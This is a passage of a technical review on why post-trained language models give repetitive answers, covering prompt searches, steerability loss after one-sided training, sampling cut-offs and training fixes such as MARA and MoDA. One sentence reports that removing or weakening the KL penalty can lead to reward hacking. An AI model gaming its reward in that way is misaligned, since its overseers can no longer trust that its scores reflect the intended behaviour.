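This quantity is zero when p and q are equal, and about 0.11 when p is 0.8 and q is 0.2. SEPO averages it over tokens, answers and requests, and in both directions. When Chen and colleagues instead chose prompts by how different their wording was, variety and novelty fell substantially.

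The arithmetic of mixing prompts explains why behaviour is the right thing to compare. If a program picks among ten prompts at random, two answers come from the same prompt 10% of the time and from different prompts 90% of the time. The expected difference between two answers is therefore

0.1 × average difference within a prompt + 0.9 × average difference between prompts

If all ten prompts produce the same distribution of answers, the two averages are equal. The gain comes entirely from prompts that produce different distributions. The search for these prompts took 640 calls to the model that writes them and ran in under half an hour on two consumer graphics cards.

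### What SEPO gains and loses

Chen and colleagues tested SEPO on three small open models (Qwen3-1.7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B) with four sets of tasks covering open-ended questions, creative writing and easy mathematics. Gemini 3 Flash graded the results from 1 to 5. The table averages over all 12 combinations of model and task set.

| | Quality | Diversity | Novelty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prompt | 3.72 | 1.92 | 1.00 |
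| Verbalized sampling | 2.35 | 2.38 | 3.67 |
| Several turns | 3.00 | 2.81 | 2.94 |
| Ten system prompts without a search | 3.50 | 2.95 | 3.05 |
| SEPO | 3.30 | 3.43 | 3.34 |

Diversity here means how much answers to a request differ from one another, and novelty means how much they differ from the model's usual answers. The direct prompt necessarily scores 1.00 on novelty because the judge compared its answers with other answers to the same prompt. SEPO raises novelty to 3.34, which shows that it moves the model away from its usual answers, though readers may not find the new ones original.

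SEPO raised diversity from 1.92 to 3.43 and lowered quality from 3.72 to 3.30, still above 3, the score for a competent answer. Ten system prompts that a language model wrote without optimization achieved 68% of SEPO's increase in diversity and 88% of its increase in novelty, and lost only about half as much quality. For someone who wants a few different drafts, writing ten sensible instructions by hand may be enough.

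Verbalized sampling had the highest novelty and the lowest quality. It had the highest diversity in several embedding-based comparisons, but not on the judge's average. Its quality depended heavily on the task. It scored between 3.3 and 3.8 with all three models on one set of open-ended questions, but between 1.1 and 1.6 on longer creative writing, so most of those answers failed.

These models have 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, far fewer than the open models in Zhang and colleagues' tests of creative writing. Verbalized sampling requires a small model to write several stories, invent probabilities and follow a format all at once. Zhang and colleagues also saw larger losses of quality in their smaller models, so the two sets of results are compatible. Together they suggest that verbalized sampling is a poor choice for long answers from a small model, but they don't show how well it works on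 the newest large models.

The best method also varied from model to model. Chen and colleagues ranked the methods by the harmonic mean of the three scores, which drops sharply if any one score is low. SEPO came first in 8 of the 12 combinations. But with Llama 3.1 8B, asking for another answer over several turns did about as well as SEPO overall and gave the most varied answers on three of the four tasks. The same method often produced little variety with Qwen3-1.7B. SEPO was weakest on easy mathematics, perhaps because changing the style of an instruction does little to change a valid solution.

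The diversity scores are the least certain part of these results. When five language models graded the same SEPO answers, their scores agreed moderately well on quality and novelty but poorly on diversity, and Gemini's diversity scores were 0.6 to 1.2 points higher than the other four models'. The team didn't collect human ratings. The exact size of the change is uncertain, but its direction is fairly secure because embeddings and word overlap also show it.

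Prompts found with one model can work for a larger one. Chen and colleagues used the ten prompts from Qwen3-1.7B unchanged with two Qwen3 models of around 30 billion parameters. Diversity rose by 2.62 points in one and 1.28 in the other, while quality fell by 0.45 and 0.11 respectively.

How much quality a prompt search gives up depends partly on how strongly it penalizes poor answers. Chen and colleagues also adapted GEPA, another prompt optimizer, to find ten prompts for Qwen3-1.7B. On one set of open-ended requests, GEPA with no penalty reached a diversity of 4.69 and a quality of 2.69. With the strongest penalty, diversity was 1.53 and quality was 3.81. At equal quality, GEPA's answers were less varied than SEPO's.

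### Better answers or only different ones

A user who takes the first answer these methods give will mostly get a different answer of equal or slightly lower quality. The clearest exception is verbalized sampling over several turns with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which raised both the average grade and the variety. A single language model gave those grades, and human raters judged only variety.

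A user who reads the whole set and keeps the best answer may do better with varied answers, even if their average quality is lower. Suppose five direct answers have an average quality of 3.7 and a standard deviation of 0.2, while five more varied ones have an average of 3.3 and a standard deviation of 0.7. If quality follows a normal distribution, the best of five is on average 1.16 standard deviations above the mean, or about 3.9 for the direct answers and 4.1 for the varied ones. The averages in this example resemble those from SEPO, but the standard deviations are invented. In their main comparisons, all three teams report average quality instead of the quality of the best answer.

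The closest to a direct measurement is the share of answers that were both good and novel, scoring at least 3 on each scale. With Qwen3-1.7B, Chen and colleagues found that 35.5% of answers from ten unoptimized system prompts met this standard, compared with 48.1% from SEPO. A simpler version, which generated 640 prompts independently and kept ten using SEPO's selection rule without revising any, reached 51.5%. So searching for prompts can make usable, unfamiliar answers more common, though a score of 3 means competent, which is some way short of excellent.

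Sometimes the user wants the whole set of answers, and variety then improves the result directly. In the earlier version of their paper, Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash write 1,000 competition-style mathematics questions with each prompting method. They then fine-tuned three small models on these questions, with solutions from another model, and averaged the results over three mathematics tests.

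| Source of the training questions | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 27.2 | 30.5 | 40.7 |
| Direct prompt | 26.1 / 24.9 | 31.4 / 29.5 | 34.5 / 36.9 |
| Plain list | 30.5 / 28.2 | 31.0 / 31.7 | 42.1 / 42.5 |
| Verbalized sampling | 32.7 / 28.6 | 33.6 / 33.3 | 45.5 / 42.8 |

In each pair, the first figure is for questions from GPT-4.1 and the second for questions from Gemini. Training on questions from the direct prompt made the models worse in five of six cases. Questions from the plain list helped in all six, and verbalized sampling added a further 0.3 to 3.4 points. The smallest of these differences could easily be chance, but all six are in the same direction. A model may learn more from a thousand different problems than from variations on a few, even if no individual question is better.

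When models simulate people, more varied answers can also be more accurate. Zhang and colleagues had models play a person being asked to donate to charity, and compared the results with real conversations. With verbalized sampling, the amounts donated were closer to the human distribution, and GPT-4.1 did about as well as a small model fine-tuned on human conversations. The simulated replies were still harder to read than the human ones.

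None of the three teams included String Seed of Thought in its main comparisons, so how it ranks against the other methods is unknown. Most tests that compare methods also used small open models or models from 2024 and 2025. Newer models such as Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 still repeat themselves across lists, but their results don't show which method suits them best.

For stories and jokes, the benefit of asking for several answers depends on who or what chooses among them. A reader who knows what they want can pick the gap-year joke from a list of five. An automatic judge that favors familiar text, as the raters did, may pick the police report every time.

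## Where prompting and sampling stop working

A prompt can bring out an unusual answer only if the model still acts on the request. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer, 2026) tested whether training can weaken this ability by training models to favour one side of everyday value questions. The models then became much worse at taking the other side, even when explicitly told to.

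The experiment separates default behaviour from steerability. An assistant that suggests a chicken recipe to someone who hasn't mentioned a diet is showing its default. If it switches to a vegan recipe on request, it is steerable. A model can have a very narrow default and still be fully steerable, and many of the prompting methods in the previous sections depend on this.

### Training toward one side

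Dierking and colleagues used CDEval, a set of 2,953 questions about everyday decisions, each with two possible actions. GPT-4 wrote the questions, which cover six cultural dimensions such as individualism versus collectivism, and research students reviewed them. One question is whether to plan a trip in detail or leave the itinerary open, and another is whether to defend your view against a team leader or defer. Both actions are reasonable, so a model that can't be steered toward one of them isn't just avoiding wrong answers.

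For each dimension, the researchers trained one copy of a model toward each side, for 12 runs per model and method. They used SFT on Llama-3.1, Gemma-4 and GPT-4.1 mini, RLHF on Llama-3.1, and DPO on GPT-4.1 mini. All the training questions were multiple choice with neutral wording, and none asked the model to adopt a viewpoint. They held out 1,536 questions for testing, including every question about work or family.

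They then ran three tests:

- **Default:** The model gets a neutral question, and the score is how often it prefers the trained side.
- **Steerability:** The prompt describes one side as a principle and orders the model to follow it without exception. A question counts only if the model follows the order for both sides.
- **Recognition:** The prompt gives the same description but asks which of the two actions fits it better. Again, the model has to be right for both sides.

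A model would pass the steerability and recognition tests on about 25% of questions by guessing at random, and on none by picking the same action regardless of the prompt.

The table gives the averages for Llama-3.1 after three passes of SFT, and after a later repair that trained the model on recognition questions. In the free-form rows, Llama answers in its own words and GPT-5.6-Luna rates Llama's position. A score of 4 is neutral and 7 is full agreement with the trained or requested side.

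| | Before training | After SFT | After recognition training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default on the trained side | 50% | 100% | 90% |
| Steerability | 88% | 0.9% | 95% |
| Recognition | 76% | 11% | 94% |
| Free-form default | 4.00 | 6.09 | 5.44 |
| Free-form steerability, average of both sides | 6.28 | 5.85 | 6.63 |

Each dimension has one run toward each side, so any initial preference cancels out in the average. The untrained model would therefore get the 50% and 4.00 in the first column whether or not it was neutral.

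### More training and a weaker penalty

Most of the multiple-choice steerability disappeared early in training. After 48 of more than 1,300 updates, Llama-3.1 was steerable on only 27% of questions. In the five dimensions where the untrained model had a clear preference, steerability fell faster when training pushed against that preference.

With DPO, steerability depended heavily on the strength of the KL penalty. GPT-4.1 mini stayed steerable on more than 80% of questions at β = 2 but on fewer than 25% at β = 0.05, where a smaller β means a weaker penalty. (Dierking and colleagues define β as the inverse of the penalty strength, so these values are converted to the usual definition.) The model's default moved almost completely to the trained side at every setting. So a model can have a narrow default and remain steerable, at least when the penalty is strong.

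The RLHF runs show the same pattern on multiple-choice questions. As the penalty weakened, the default was on the trained side more often, rising from 52% of the time at β = 0.2 to 69% at 0.05 and 92% at 0.001. Steerability fell over training at every setting, and faster when the penalty was weaker. In the free-form answers, however, weakening the penalty moved the default but didn't reduce steerability further. The final steerability score was 4.31 at β = 0.1 and 5.38 at β = 0.001, both down from 6.28. The drop depended on the length of training, and after 48 updates every run still scored about 6 or higher.

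The RLHF runs may have damaged the models in a way that ordinary RLHF would not. The multiple-choice test compares the probabilities of the letters A and B. Untrained models gave these letters more than 90% of the next-token probability, but after RLHF the average was between 13% and 41%, depending on β. The objective may explain this drop, because it computed both the reward and the penalty from the relative probabilities of the two actions and did nothing to keep their combined probability high. In ordinary RLHF, the penalty covers everything the model writes. The steerability figures for RLHF are therefore weaker evidence than those for SFT. After SFT, six of the 12 final Llama models still gave the letters at least 80% of the probability, and those six were steerable on at most 0.9% of questions.

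The model's default answers mostly followed the trained preference even when the preference data wasn't unanimous. When the team reversed the preference on a random 25% of the training questions, the default at β = 0.001 was still on the trained side 93% of the time. With 45% reversed, it was on that side 70% of the time. With 25% reversed, the reward model had evidently learned the majority position and applied it to nearly every question. But random reversals are more like noise than like a minority of people with consistent views, so this doesn't test how training treats a real minority.

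### New topics and free-form answers

SFT also affected the models' answers on topics they hadn't trained on. Llama-3.1 was steerable on about 1% of questions about work and 1% about family, compared with 0.5% of new questions on topics it had trained on. The model had learned a general preference for one side, not just answers to particular questions.

The new default also appeared in free-form answers, although training had used only multiple choice. But free-form answers remained much more steerable. When Dierking and colleagues told Llama-3.1 to take the side opposed to its training, its free-form score fell from 6.28 to 4.89 after 1,314 updates, and ended at 5.12. After 1,314 updates, the same model was steerable on only 0.7% of the multiple-choice versions. It almost never chose the requested action from a list of two, but its free-form answers still leaned toward that action on average.

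In a sample of 75 free-form answers per checkpoint, GPT-4.1 mini's steerability also stayed high for most of the training and declined only at the last two checkpoints. The multiple-choice test therefore exaggerates how completely the other view has disappeared. A user could still get a mild version of that view by asking for an explanation instead of a choice.

### Can't or won't?

A steering prompt can fail because the model can't identify which action the requested view calls for, or because it can identify the action but still picks its usual one. Dierking and colleagues call these "can't" and "won't" failures and use the recognition test to separate them. Recognition and steerability usually failed on the same questions, so they conclude that only a small share of the failures are "won't" cases.

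A model that fails the recognition test may still have the knowledge, though. If it had forgotten what individualism means, it would have to guess, and guessing passes about 25% of questions. Llama-3.1 passed only 11% after SFT, which suggests that it was picking the trained action whatever the prompt asked, even when the prompt asked only for a match. The free-form answers also suggest that some of the knowledge remained, because a model can hardly argue for a position that it can't identify.

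Passing this recognition test can't be a strict requirement for steering. Before training, Llama-3.1 was steerable on 88% of questions but passed the test on only 76%, so it followed the instruction on at least half of the questions where it failed to recognise the matching action.

A smaller experiment used political survey questions from the Pew Research Center, with the majority positions of very liberal Democrats and very conservative Republicans as the two sides. After SFT toward one group, steerability fell from 46% to 31% while recognition rose from 13% to 33%, so a loss of recognition can't explain the drop in steerability.

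### Restoring steerability through recognition

Dierking and colleagues next took the final Llama-3.1 models from SFT and trained them only on recognition questions, with correct answers for both sides. None of these questions included an instruction to adopt a view. Both recognition and steerability rose from near zero to over 90% after a few updates, and the default mostly stayed where it was after SFT.

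Steerability returned to at least 77% in all 12 models. In ten of them, the default stayed on the trained side for at least 92% of questions, but that share fell to 74% in one model and 35% in another, so the repair sometimes undid the original training. The repair also worked for questions about work and family. On the Pew political questions, it raised steerability from 31% to 66%, well above the 46% before any training.

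The models recovered after a small number of updates, and relearning six value dimensions from scratch would probably have taken longer. This suggests that SFT had mostly stopped the prompt from influencing the answer and had left the underlying knowledge in place. Better recognition may not have caused the recovery, though. The recognition and steering prompts contain the same descriptions and share much of their wording, so the extra training may just have taught the models to use the description again. Under either explanation, developers could restore steerability without giving up the default they chose. Users can't, because it requires changing the model's weights.

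After the repair, seven of the 12 models gave the letters A and B less than 20% of the next-token probability. The five models with the most reliable measurements could still be steered on an average of 95% of questions. The judge accepted 87% of the free-form answers as valid, but only 21% of one model's answers.

### From one-sided training to deployed models

Developers of commercial assistants combine many training objectives rather than relying on a few hundred multiple-choice questions that all favour the same side. Their data usually include requests to adopt a role, a style or a point of view, which may preserve steerability in the way that recognition questions restored it. The near-zero figures are therefore evidence of what sustained one-sided training can do, not of how steerable any current product is. Dierking and colleagues say they don't mean to characterise deployed models.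 They also trained each configuration only once, so they can't estimate how much the results would vary between runs.

Some evidence suggests that a milder loss occurs in practice. Dierking and colleagues cite a comparison by Sorensen and others in which released instruction-tuned models were less steerable than their base models across a broad set of tasks. The persona experiments by Hu and colleagues also fit this pattern, since no role restored refusals in the two models fine-tuned without safety examples.

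The formula for the target distribution doesn't directly predict any of this, because it treats each prompt separately. A model with unlimited flexibility could learn a one-sided answer to the neutral question without changing its answer to the steering prompt. In real models, training on one prompt also affects the answers to others. The KL penalty applies only to the prompts used in training, so it limits changes in the answers to other prompts at best indirectly.

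### Temperature can't reorder the options

The usual sampling methods recover few of the answers that a prompt can't bring out. *Sampling More, Getting Less* (Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues, 2026) explains why. One of its examples is GPT-5.5, which repeatedly gives "Valparaíso, Chile" when asked to name a random city.

Temperature changes the gaps between token probabilities but never their order, so the most likely first token stays the most likely at any setting. A prompt can change the order, for example by asking for a city in Africa, which makes Nairobi a more likely answer than Valparaíso.

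Raising the temperature can't undo the sharpening from preference training, even when that sharpening looks like a lower temperature. In the earlier example, two jokes were equally common, one with a single wording and the other with ten, and typicality bias raised the first joke's share to 91%. If the first token decides which joke the model tells, a temperature of 2 takes the square root of the odds at that token, which reduces them from 10:1 to about 3.2:1. The first joke still gets 76%, not the original 50%, because sampling adjusts each token's probabilities without accounting for how many complete answers could follow.

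### Valid tokens don't always rank first

A higher temperature also makes nonsense more likely, so developers often combine it with a cut-off that discards unlikely tokens. There are three common rules:

- Top-k keeps the k most likely tokens.
- Top-p keeps the most likely tokens until their probabilities add up to p.
- Min-p keeps every token whose probability is at least a set fraction of the top token's.

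All three assume that tokens leading to acceptable answers rank above tokens that don't. Banayeeanzade and colleagues call this property order calibration and find that models often lack it.

In one test, researchers took a half-written answer and tried many possible next tokens. For each token, the model completed the text with its most likely continuation, and a language model judged whether the result was valid. In a story written by Qwen3.5-35B, valid and invalid tokens were mixed far down the model's token ranking, so a strict cut-off excluded many valid tokens and a loose one admitted many invalid ones. The researchers kept finding more valid tokens as they extended the cut-off to rank 80,000.

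Suppose that 40 next tokens are valid and lead to equally many good answers, and that a cut-off keeps ten tokens, eight of them valid. Its precision is 80%, but its recall is only 20%, because it drops the other 32 valid tokens. These losses multiply as the answer gets longer. Even a rule that kept 80% of the valid continuations at every step would leave only about 11% of the valid answers reachable after ten steps.

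Larger models did slightly better overall. But when the team fixed precision at 80%, recall stayed low and didn't rise steadily with size.

To see how much variety the cut-offs lose, Banayeeanzade and colleagues compared them with a filter that allowed only tokens the judge had marked as valid. They applied the filter only to the first two tokens of each answer, then let the model continue normally. For the other methods, they searched over temperatures and cut-offs and kept the most varied results that were at least 80% valid. The scores measure the average difference in meaning between answers.

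| Method | Difference in meaning |
|---|---|
| Only tokens marked as valid | 0.40 |
| Top-k | 0.33 |
| Min-p | 0.29 |
| Top-p | 0.25 |
| No cut-off | 0.25 |

Each figure has a reported spread of 0.11 to 0.15, so the exact ranking is uncertain. The filter isn't practical because someone must complete and judge an answer for every candidate token. Still, the gap suggests the models could write other valid answers that they rarely produce with ordinary cut-offs.

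### A sharp peak and a long tail

Sampling would face a trade-off even if every valid token ranked above every invalid one. Banayeeanzade and colleagues found that the probabilities typically fall steeply over the first few tokens and then slowly over a very long tail. They call the resulting problem a failure of shape calibration. A low temperature keeps nearly all the probability on a few top tokens, while a high one moves much of it into the tail, where invalid tokens are individually unlikely but very numerous.

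Suppose an answer has ten positions, each with two valid tokens, so there are 1,024 valid answers. At every position, the valid tokens rank first and second in probability, and each token is a tenth as likely as the one ranked above it.

| | Temperature 1 | Temperature 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a valid token at one position | 99% | 90% |
| Chance that the whole answer is valid | 90% | 35% |
| Effective number of valid answers, out of 1,024 | 21 | 248 |

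Doubling the temperature makes the valid answers about 12 times as varied, but it also makes nearly two thirds of all answers invalid. Banayeeanzade and colleagues prove a general version of this trade-off for probabilities that fall by a constant factor. As the required share of valid answers approaches 100%, the proportion of valid answers that the model effectively uses at least halves with each position that offers a choice.

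One test of the argument used tasks for which every valid answer was known. Olmo-3-7B-Instruct had to write strings of two, three or four random digits, so all strings of the right length were equally good. The trade-off between validity and variety became steeper as the strings got longer. For three digits, a few strings were orders of magnitude more likely than the rest.

Results were better when the task was to name a US state. The researchers gave the sampling program the number of valid tokens at each step for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, without identifying them. With the temperature also adjusted, the answers were always valid and covered all the states evenly. The model had ranked the valid tokens first, so the ordinary cut-offs failed only because they kept the wrong number of tokens. With random digits, knowing the number of valid tokens was not enough for high variety, because some valid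 tokens ranked too low.

These results apply to methods that use only the order and size of the probabilities. A sampling program that could check whether candidate answers are valid might do much better. The study also doesn't identify which stage of training causes the miscalibration, so it isn't direct evidence about RLHF.

### Can a prompt undo the collapse?

Karouzos and colleagues conclude from their study of Olmo 3 that diversity collapse "cannot be addressed at inference time alone", meaning without further training. Zhang and colleagues report that verbalized sampling kept about two thirds of the base model's variety after preference training. The two claims rest on very different experiments, so they may not contradict each other.

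Karouzos and colleagues tested whether writing out a chain of reasoning was itself making the answers alike, since a model might settle on one answer while reasoning and then repeat it. They started each reply of the three Think models with an empty reasoning section, so that the models had to answer at once. They otherwise sampled as before and again compared only the final answers.

Variety changed little on nearly all of the 15 tasks. The largest exception was stories, where semantic diversity rose by 0.046, about a seventh of what training had removed. Accuracy fell by 18% on school mathematics and by 32% on the coding test HumanEval. The reasoning improved the models' accuracy but was not the main cause of their uniformity.

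This is good evidence that the narrowing is in the trained weights rather than the reasoning format. It doesn't support the broader conclusion about inference, because skipping the reasoning still leaves a prompt for one answer, with no mention of variety. Karouzos and colleagues also cite earlier work in which temperature failed to recover variety, but they didn't test requests for several answers, verbalized sampling or a set of system prompts.

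Their results do show that drawing more samples helps little once a model has collapsed. Voting, which means taking the most common of 16 answers, improved the base model's accuracy on school mathematics by 24%, but the finished Think model's by only 0.4%, partly because the Think model was already right 93% of the time. A fairer comparison is between two models that both solved about 49% of a set of algebra problems. The one with twice as much variety among its correct answers gained 15% from voting, and the other, a Think model without its reasoning, gained 7%. On questions about common misconceptions, voting made every model less accurate, because the most common answer was often the misconception.

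Both teams' measurements may be right. Zhang and colleagues tested poems by Tülu 3 70B, a model ten times the size of the Olmo 3 models and trained on different data. Their score also doesn't show whether the kinds of poem that returned were the ones the base model wrote. Collapse can be built into the weights and still depend on the prompt, as the free-form answers in the steering experiment suggest.

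### An experiment that would decide

Researchers would have to test both kinds of intervention on the same models to settle the question. Olmo 3 is suitable because checkpoints are available from each stage of training. For each checkpoint, they could collect the same number of stories in five ways: with the direct prompt, the direct prompt and no reasoning, a plain request for a list, verbalized sampling, and prompts that name a particular kind of story. They should repeat each request many times to detect lists that recur.

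The measures would also have to match. One score for the average difference in meaning between stories would allow comparison with both earlier studies, and human readers could judge which stories were competent without knowing their source. The researchers should also sort a large sample of the base model's stories into kinds and count how many of those kinds each prompt brings back. Otherwise a prompt could score well by producing new stories that have little to do with what training removed.

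If prompting can't repair the collapse, the finished Think model should stay near its present score of 0.20 on stories, whatever the prompt. If the result from Tülu 3 carries over, verbalized sampling should raise the score to about 0.36, two thirds of the base model's 0.54. If it doesn't, the prompts that name a kind of story would help explain why. If the model writes a competent ghost story on request but never includes one in a list, it still has the ability, but the list prompt doesn't elicit it. If it can't write one even on request, the problem has to be fixed in training.

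## Training that keeps more modes within a prompt's reach

In *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026) had eight open base models and their official instruction-tuned versions write stories beginning "Once upon a time". A language model labelled each story by location, genre, main character's name and five other attributes, and the team measured the entropy of the labels. Larger base models wrote more varied stories, while larger instruction-tuned models mostly wrote less varied ones. Asking for several stories in one context helped but didn't close the gap. Changing how developers train the model may preserve variety that prompting can't recover.

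### Raising the reward of rare good answers

With an ordinary KL penalty, equally rewarded answers keep the ratio they had in the reference model. GX-Chen and colleagues used the same formula to find out what reward would make them equally likely. Answers A and B have the same probability in the target when

r(B) − r(A) = β × [ log π_ref(A) − log π_ref(B) ]

Their method, mode anchored reward augmentation (MARA), adds exactly this difference. It counts every answer above a chosen reward threshold as good and takes the good answer with the highest reference probability, z, as an anchor. Each good answer y then gets the reward

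r_new(y) = r(z) + β × [ log π_ref(z) − log π_ref(y) ]

Answers below the threshold keep their old reward. Putting the new reward into the target formula gives each good answer the weight

π_ref(y) × e^(r_new(y)/β) = π_ref(y) × e^(r(z)/β) × π_ref(z) / π_ref(y) = π_ref(z) × e^(r(z)/β)

The answer's own reference probability cancels, so all good answers have the same weight.

In the earlier example, a model solves a problem by a standard method in 9% of attempts and by an unusual one in 1%. If each method is treated as a single text and both earn a reward of 1, the target split under ordinary training with a small β is 90 to 10. At β = 0.1, MARA makes the target 50 to 50 by raising the unusual method's reward by 0.1 × ln 9, or about 0.22. At β = 0.001, a bonus of about 0.002 is enough.

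During training, MARA can adjust rewards only for answers in the current batch, and it picks the anchor from among them. It therefore corrects a training target that is too narrow, but it can't give a bonus to a method the model never samples.

The formula also equalises the probabilities of exact texts rather than kinds of answer, so a joke with ten good wordings gets ten times the probability of a joke with one. Longer answers get larger bonuses, because each extra token lowers π_ref. If tokens have an average log-probability of −0.5, a good answer of 200 tokens gets a bonus 50β larger than a good answer of 100 tokens. The difference is 0.05 at β = 0.001 but 5 at β = 0.1, which is five times the usual reward for a correct answer.

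On the task of outputting 1 or 2 at random, many MARA runs came close to an even split, while nearly all the ordinary runs had collapsed. The results on real chat prompts, with Qwen3-1.7B, were more mixed:

| | Distinct kinds of answer | Difference in meaning | Score from a separate reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 4.01 | 0.220 | 1.17 |
| GRPO | 3.96 | 0.193 | 1.32 |
| RLOO, a similar method | 3.88 | 0.192 | 1.28 |
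| MARA, reverse-KL penalty | 4.14 | 0.186 | 1.45 |
| MARA, forward-KL penalty | 4.62 | 0.193 | 1.60 |

The version with a forward-KL penalty gave more kinds of answer than RLOO, by about two standard errors, and its answers scored higher. Neither version made the answers differ more in meaning.

Something similar happened when GX-Chen and colleagues applied MARA to a model that proposes drug molecules. On one task, it found more distinct high-scoring molecules than the standard method (6,834 compared with 6,569), but they covered fewer modes, with 59 structurally separate groups instead of 67.

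### Dividing the reward by frequency

Inverse probability scaling, the correction that Sinha and colleagues tested on HypoSpace, divides each answer's reward by the share of the group that reached the same outcome, even if the texts differ. Suppose six of eight attempts succeed with the standard method, one succeeds with an unusual method and one fails. Each standard solution gets a reward of 1 / (6/8) = 1.33 and the unusual one gets 1 / (1/8) = 8, so each method's total reward is 8.

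Without a KL penalty, training under this rule converges to a distribution in which each outcome's probability is proportional to its reward. Two outcomes with rewards of 1 and 0.8, for example, get 56% and 44%. MARA would give each 50% if both passed its threshold.

Giving each outcome a probability proportional to its reward is risky when bad answers earn a little reward. If two correct outcomes earn 1 each and a hundred different wrong ones earn 0.1 each, the wrong ones end up with 83% of the probability. The method also needs a rule for deciding when two answers are the same outcome. A program can check this for Boolean formulas, but for stories somebody has to define what counts as the same plot.

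Like MARA, the method can't reward an outcome that is missing from the group. In a test on a two-dimensional grid with four equally good regions, it cut the distance between the learned and intended distributions from 0.028 to 0.003. On a four-dimensional grid with 16 such regions, it cut the distance by only about 30%.

### Fixing how often each perspective appears

For contested questions, a developer may want to set the mix of views directly. Dierking and colleagues, who found that one-sided training weakens steerability, propose adding a second penalty to the RLHF objective:

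average reward − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref) − λ × KL(p ‖ q)

Here p is the share of the model's answers that express each perspective, q is the mix the developer wants, and λ is the strength of the new penalty. They prove that the best policy gives perspective s a share proportional to

p_RLHF(s)^(1−a) × q(s)^a, with a = λ / (λ + β)

where p_RLHF is the share under ordinary RLHF. If RLHF would express one side 97% of the time and the developer wants an even split, that side gets 85% when λ = β and 59% when λ = 9β. Within each perspective, the answers keep the proportions that RLHF gave them. A model that had one stock argument for each side would still have only one for each, though it would use them more evenly.

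Their practical version, stance-distribution matching, uses one language model to decide which prompts raise the issue and another to place each answer on a scale between the two sides. It compares the pooled answers to all those prompts with the target, because estimating the mix for each prompt separately would take too many samples. Dierking and colleagues consider matching the pooled mix the more natural goal for a deployed model. But a model could meet that goal by always taking one side on questions about travel and the other on questions about work, so someone who repeated a single question would still see only one side.

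In a preliminary test with a Llama 3 model, researchers rewarded one side of one value dimension and set a target mix for another. In both settings they tried, the model moved toward the rewarded side on the first dimension and closer to the target mix on the second. They leave open whether the method preserves steerability.

### Other divergences

Replacing the KL penalty with another divergence seems simpler than changing the reward. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* showed that a forward-KL penalty doesn't necessarily widen the target, but the penalty may still help a model that can't reach its target. *The Choice of Divergence* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses forward KL and the Jensen-Shannon divergence in RLVR, and computes them on samples from the initial model. Answers that the trained model has stopped producing therefore still affect the updates.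 The paper calls this rehearsal, and reports gains in both pass@1 and pass@k on mathematics and database queries.

Other papers found more of a trade-off. In *Beyond Reverse KL* (2023), which generalised DPO to other divergences, reverse KL usually matched people's preferences best but reduced variety. *SAGE* (2026) reviews attempts to weaken, remove or replace the KL penalty in RLVR, and concludes that they can improve pass@k but often make training unstable, lead to reward hacking or lower pass@1.

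The best KL direction also depends on the distribution the penalty pulls the model towards. *Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward* (2025) uses a proxy distribution built from the model's own current predictions, and finds that forward KL does much better than reverse KL. The paper's explanation is that reverse KL forces the model to imitate an imperfect proxy, while forward KL mainly stops it from discarding plausible tokens.

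### Numbered roles

Even when a model's default answers are more varied, the user has to keep sampling until the right one comes up. Another approach is to train the model so that each mode has its own piece of text that brings it out. MoDA, the method in *Forty Shades of Blue* (September 2026), uses six such texts, "You are role 1" through "You are role 6", placed in the system prompt.

During training, the model answers each request once under every role. A reward model scores the six answers and compares them with a threshold based on five answers from the original model. An answer that passes earns a diversity reward:

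½ × (1 − cosine similarity to the closest of the other five answers)

Comparing each answer with the closest other answer prevents five near-copies from being rewarded because a sixth answer is different. Answers are also rewarded for quality and penalized for excessive length, switching language or mentioning their role. The numbers have no meaning at first, and the roles come to differ because training rewards differences between answers.

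Afterwards, a user can try all six roles and keep the preferred answer, or leave out the role for ordinary behaviour. The user can't know in advance what a given role will do. When asked for a well-received book that often appears in lists of top books, the original Qwen3-8B gave *To Kill a Mockingbird* six times out of six. The six MoDA roles gave six different books, but introduced a new repetition in the titles. Three began with "The Night", and a fourth was *The Midnight Library*.

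The table gives results for Qwen3-8B on three tests. On HypoBench, the model proposes hypotheses that would explain some data, and on PreScience it proposes research ideas. Quality scales differ between the tests.

| | Difference in meaning, before → after | Quality, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| NoveltyBench | 0.22 → 0.47 | 4.58 → 5.47 |
| HypoBench | 0.14 → 0.55 | 4.03 → 3.80 |
| PreScience | 0.16 → 0.18 | 4.25 → 3.96 |
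| NoveltyBench, with reasoning | 0.26 → 0.80 | 4.90 → 3.39 |
| HypoBench, with reasoning | 0.16 → 0.88 | 3.93 → 3.71 |
| PreScience, with reasoning | 0.14 → 0.19 | 3.79 → 3.68 |

Quality fell in five of the six rows, and the row with the largest drop also had one of the largest gains in variety. Differences as high as 0.8 may also be a warning sign, because if the measure is one minus cosine similarity, answers to the same request are nearly as different from each other as texts on different subjects.

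The paper's main result is a 265% increase in variety on open-ended chat requests. The quality figure reported with it is average accuracy on seven general tests, taken without a role, so it doesn't measure the quality of the varied answers. The average rose from 62.9% to 73.2%, but more than four fifths of the gain came from two multiple-choice tests on which rival training methods also improved. With reasoning switched on, the average rose by only one point, and accuracy on school mathematics fell from 90.3% to 83.9%.

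Training adds variety beyond what the numbered roles produce alone, since MoDA's answers were 77% more varied than those from a model given the same roles without this training. Training for variety without the quality threshold gave the most varied answers, but accuracy collapsed when the model was given the roles.

### Addresses that people can read

Springer and colleagues use descriptive tags in place of numbers. Before pretraining, a language model labels each chunk of text with tags such as "TOPIC: family relationships" or "LOCATION: Baghdad", and the new model learns to predict the tags and then the text. In supervised fine-tuning, every example contains the request, the tags for the answer, and the answer. The loss covers only the answer, so the model learns how to write a good reply for given tags but gets no direct training on which tags to choose. At the end, the model picks tags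 much as it did after pretraining and writes an answer to fit them:

P(answer | request) = sum over tags of P_pretrained(tags | request) × P_tuned(answer | request, tags)

The model normally picks the tags itself, as it did in the main experiments, and the user sees only the answer. Because the tags are plain text, a developer should also be able to select a mode directly by writing "LOCATION: Baghdad" where the model would write its tags.

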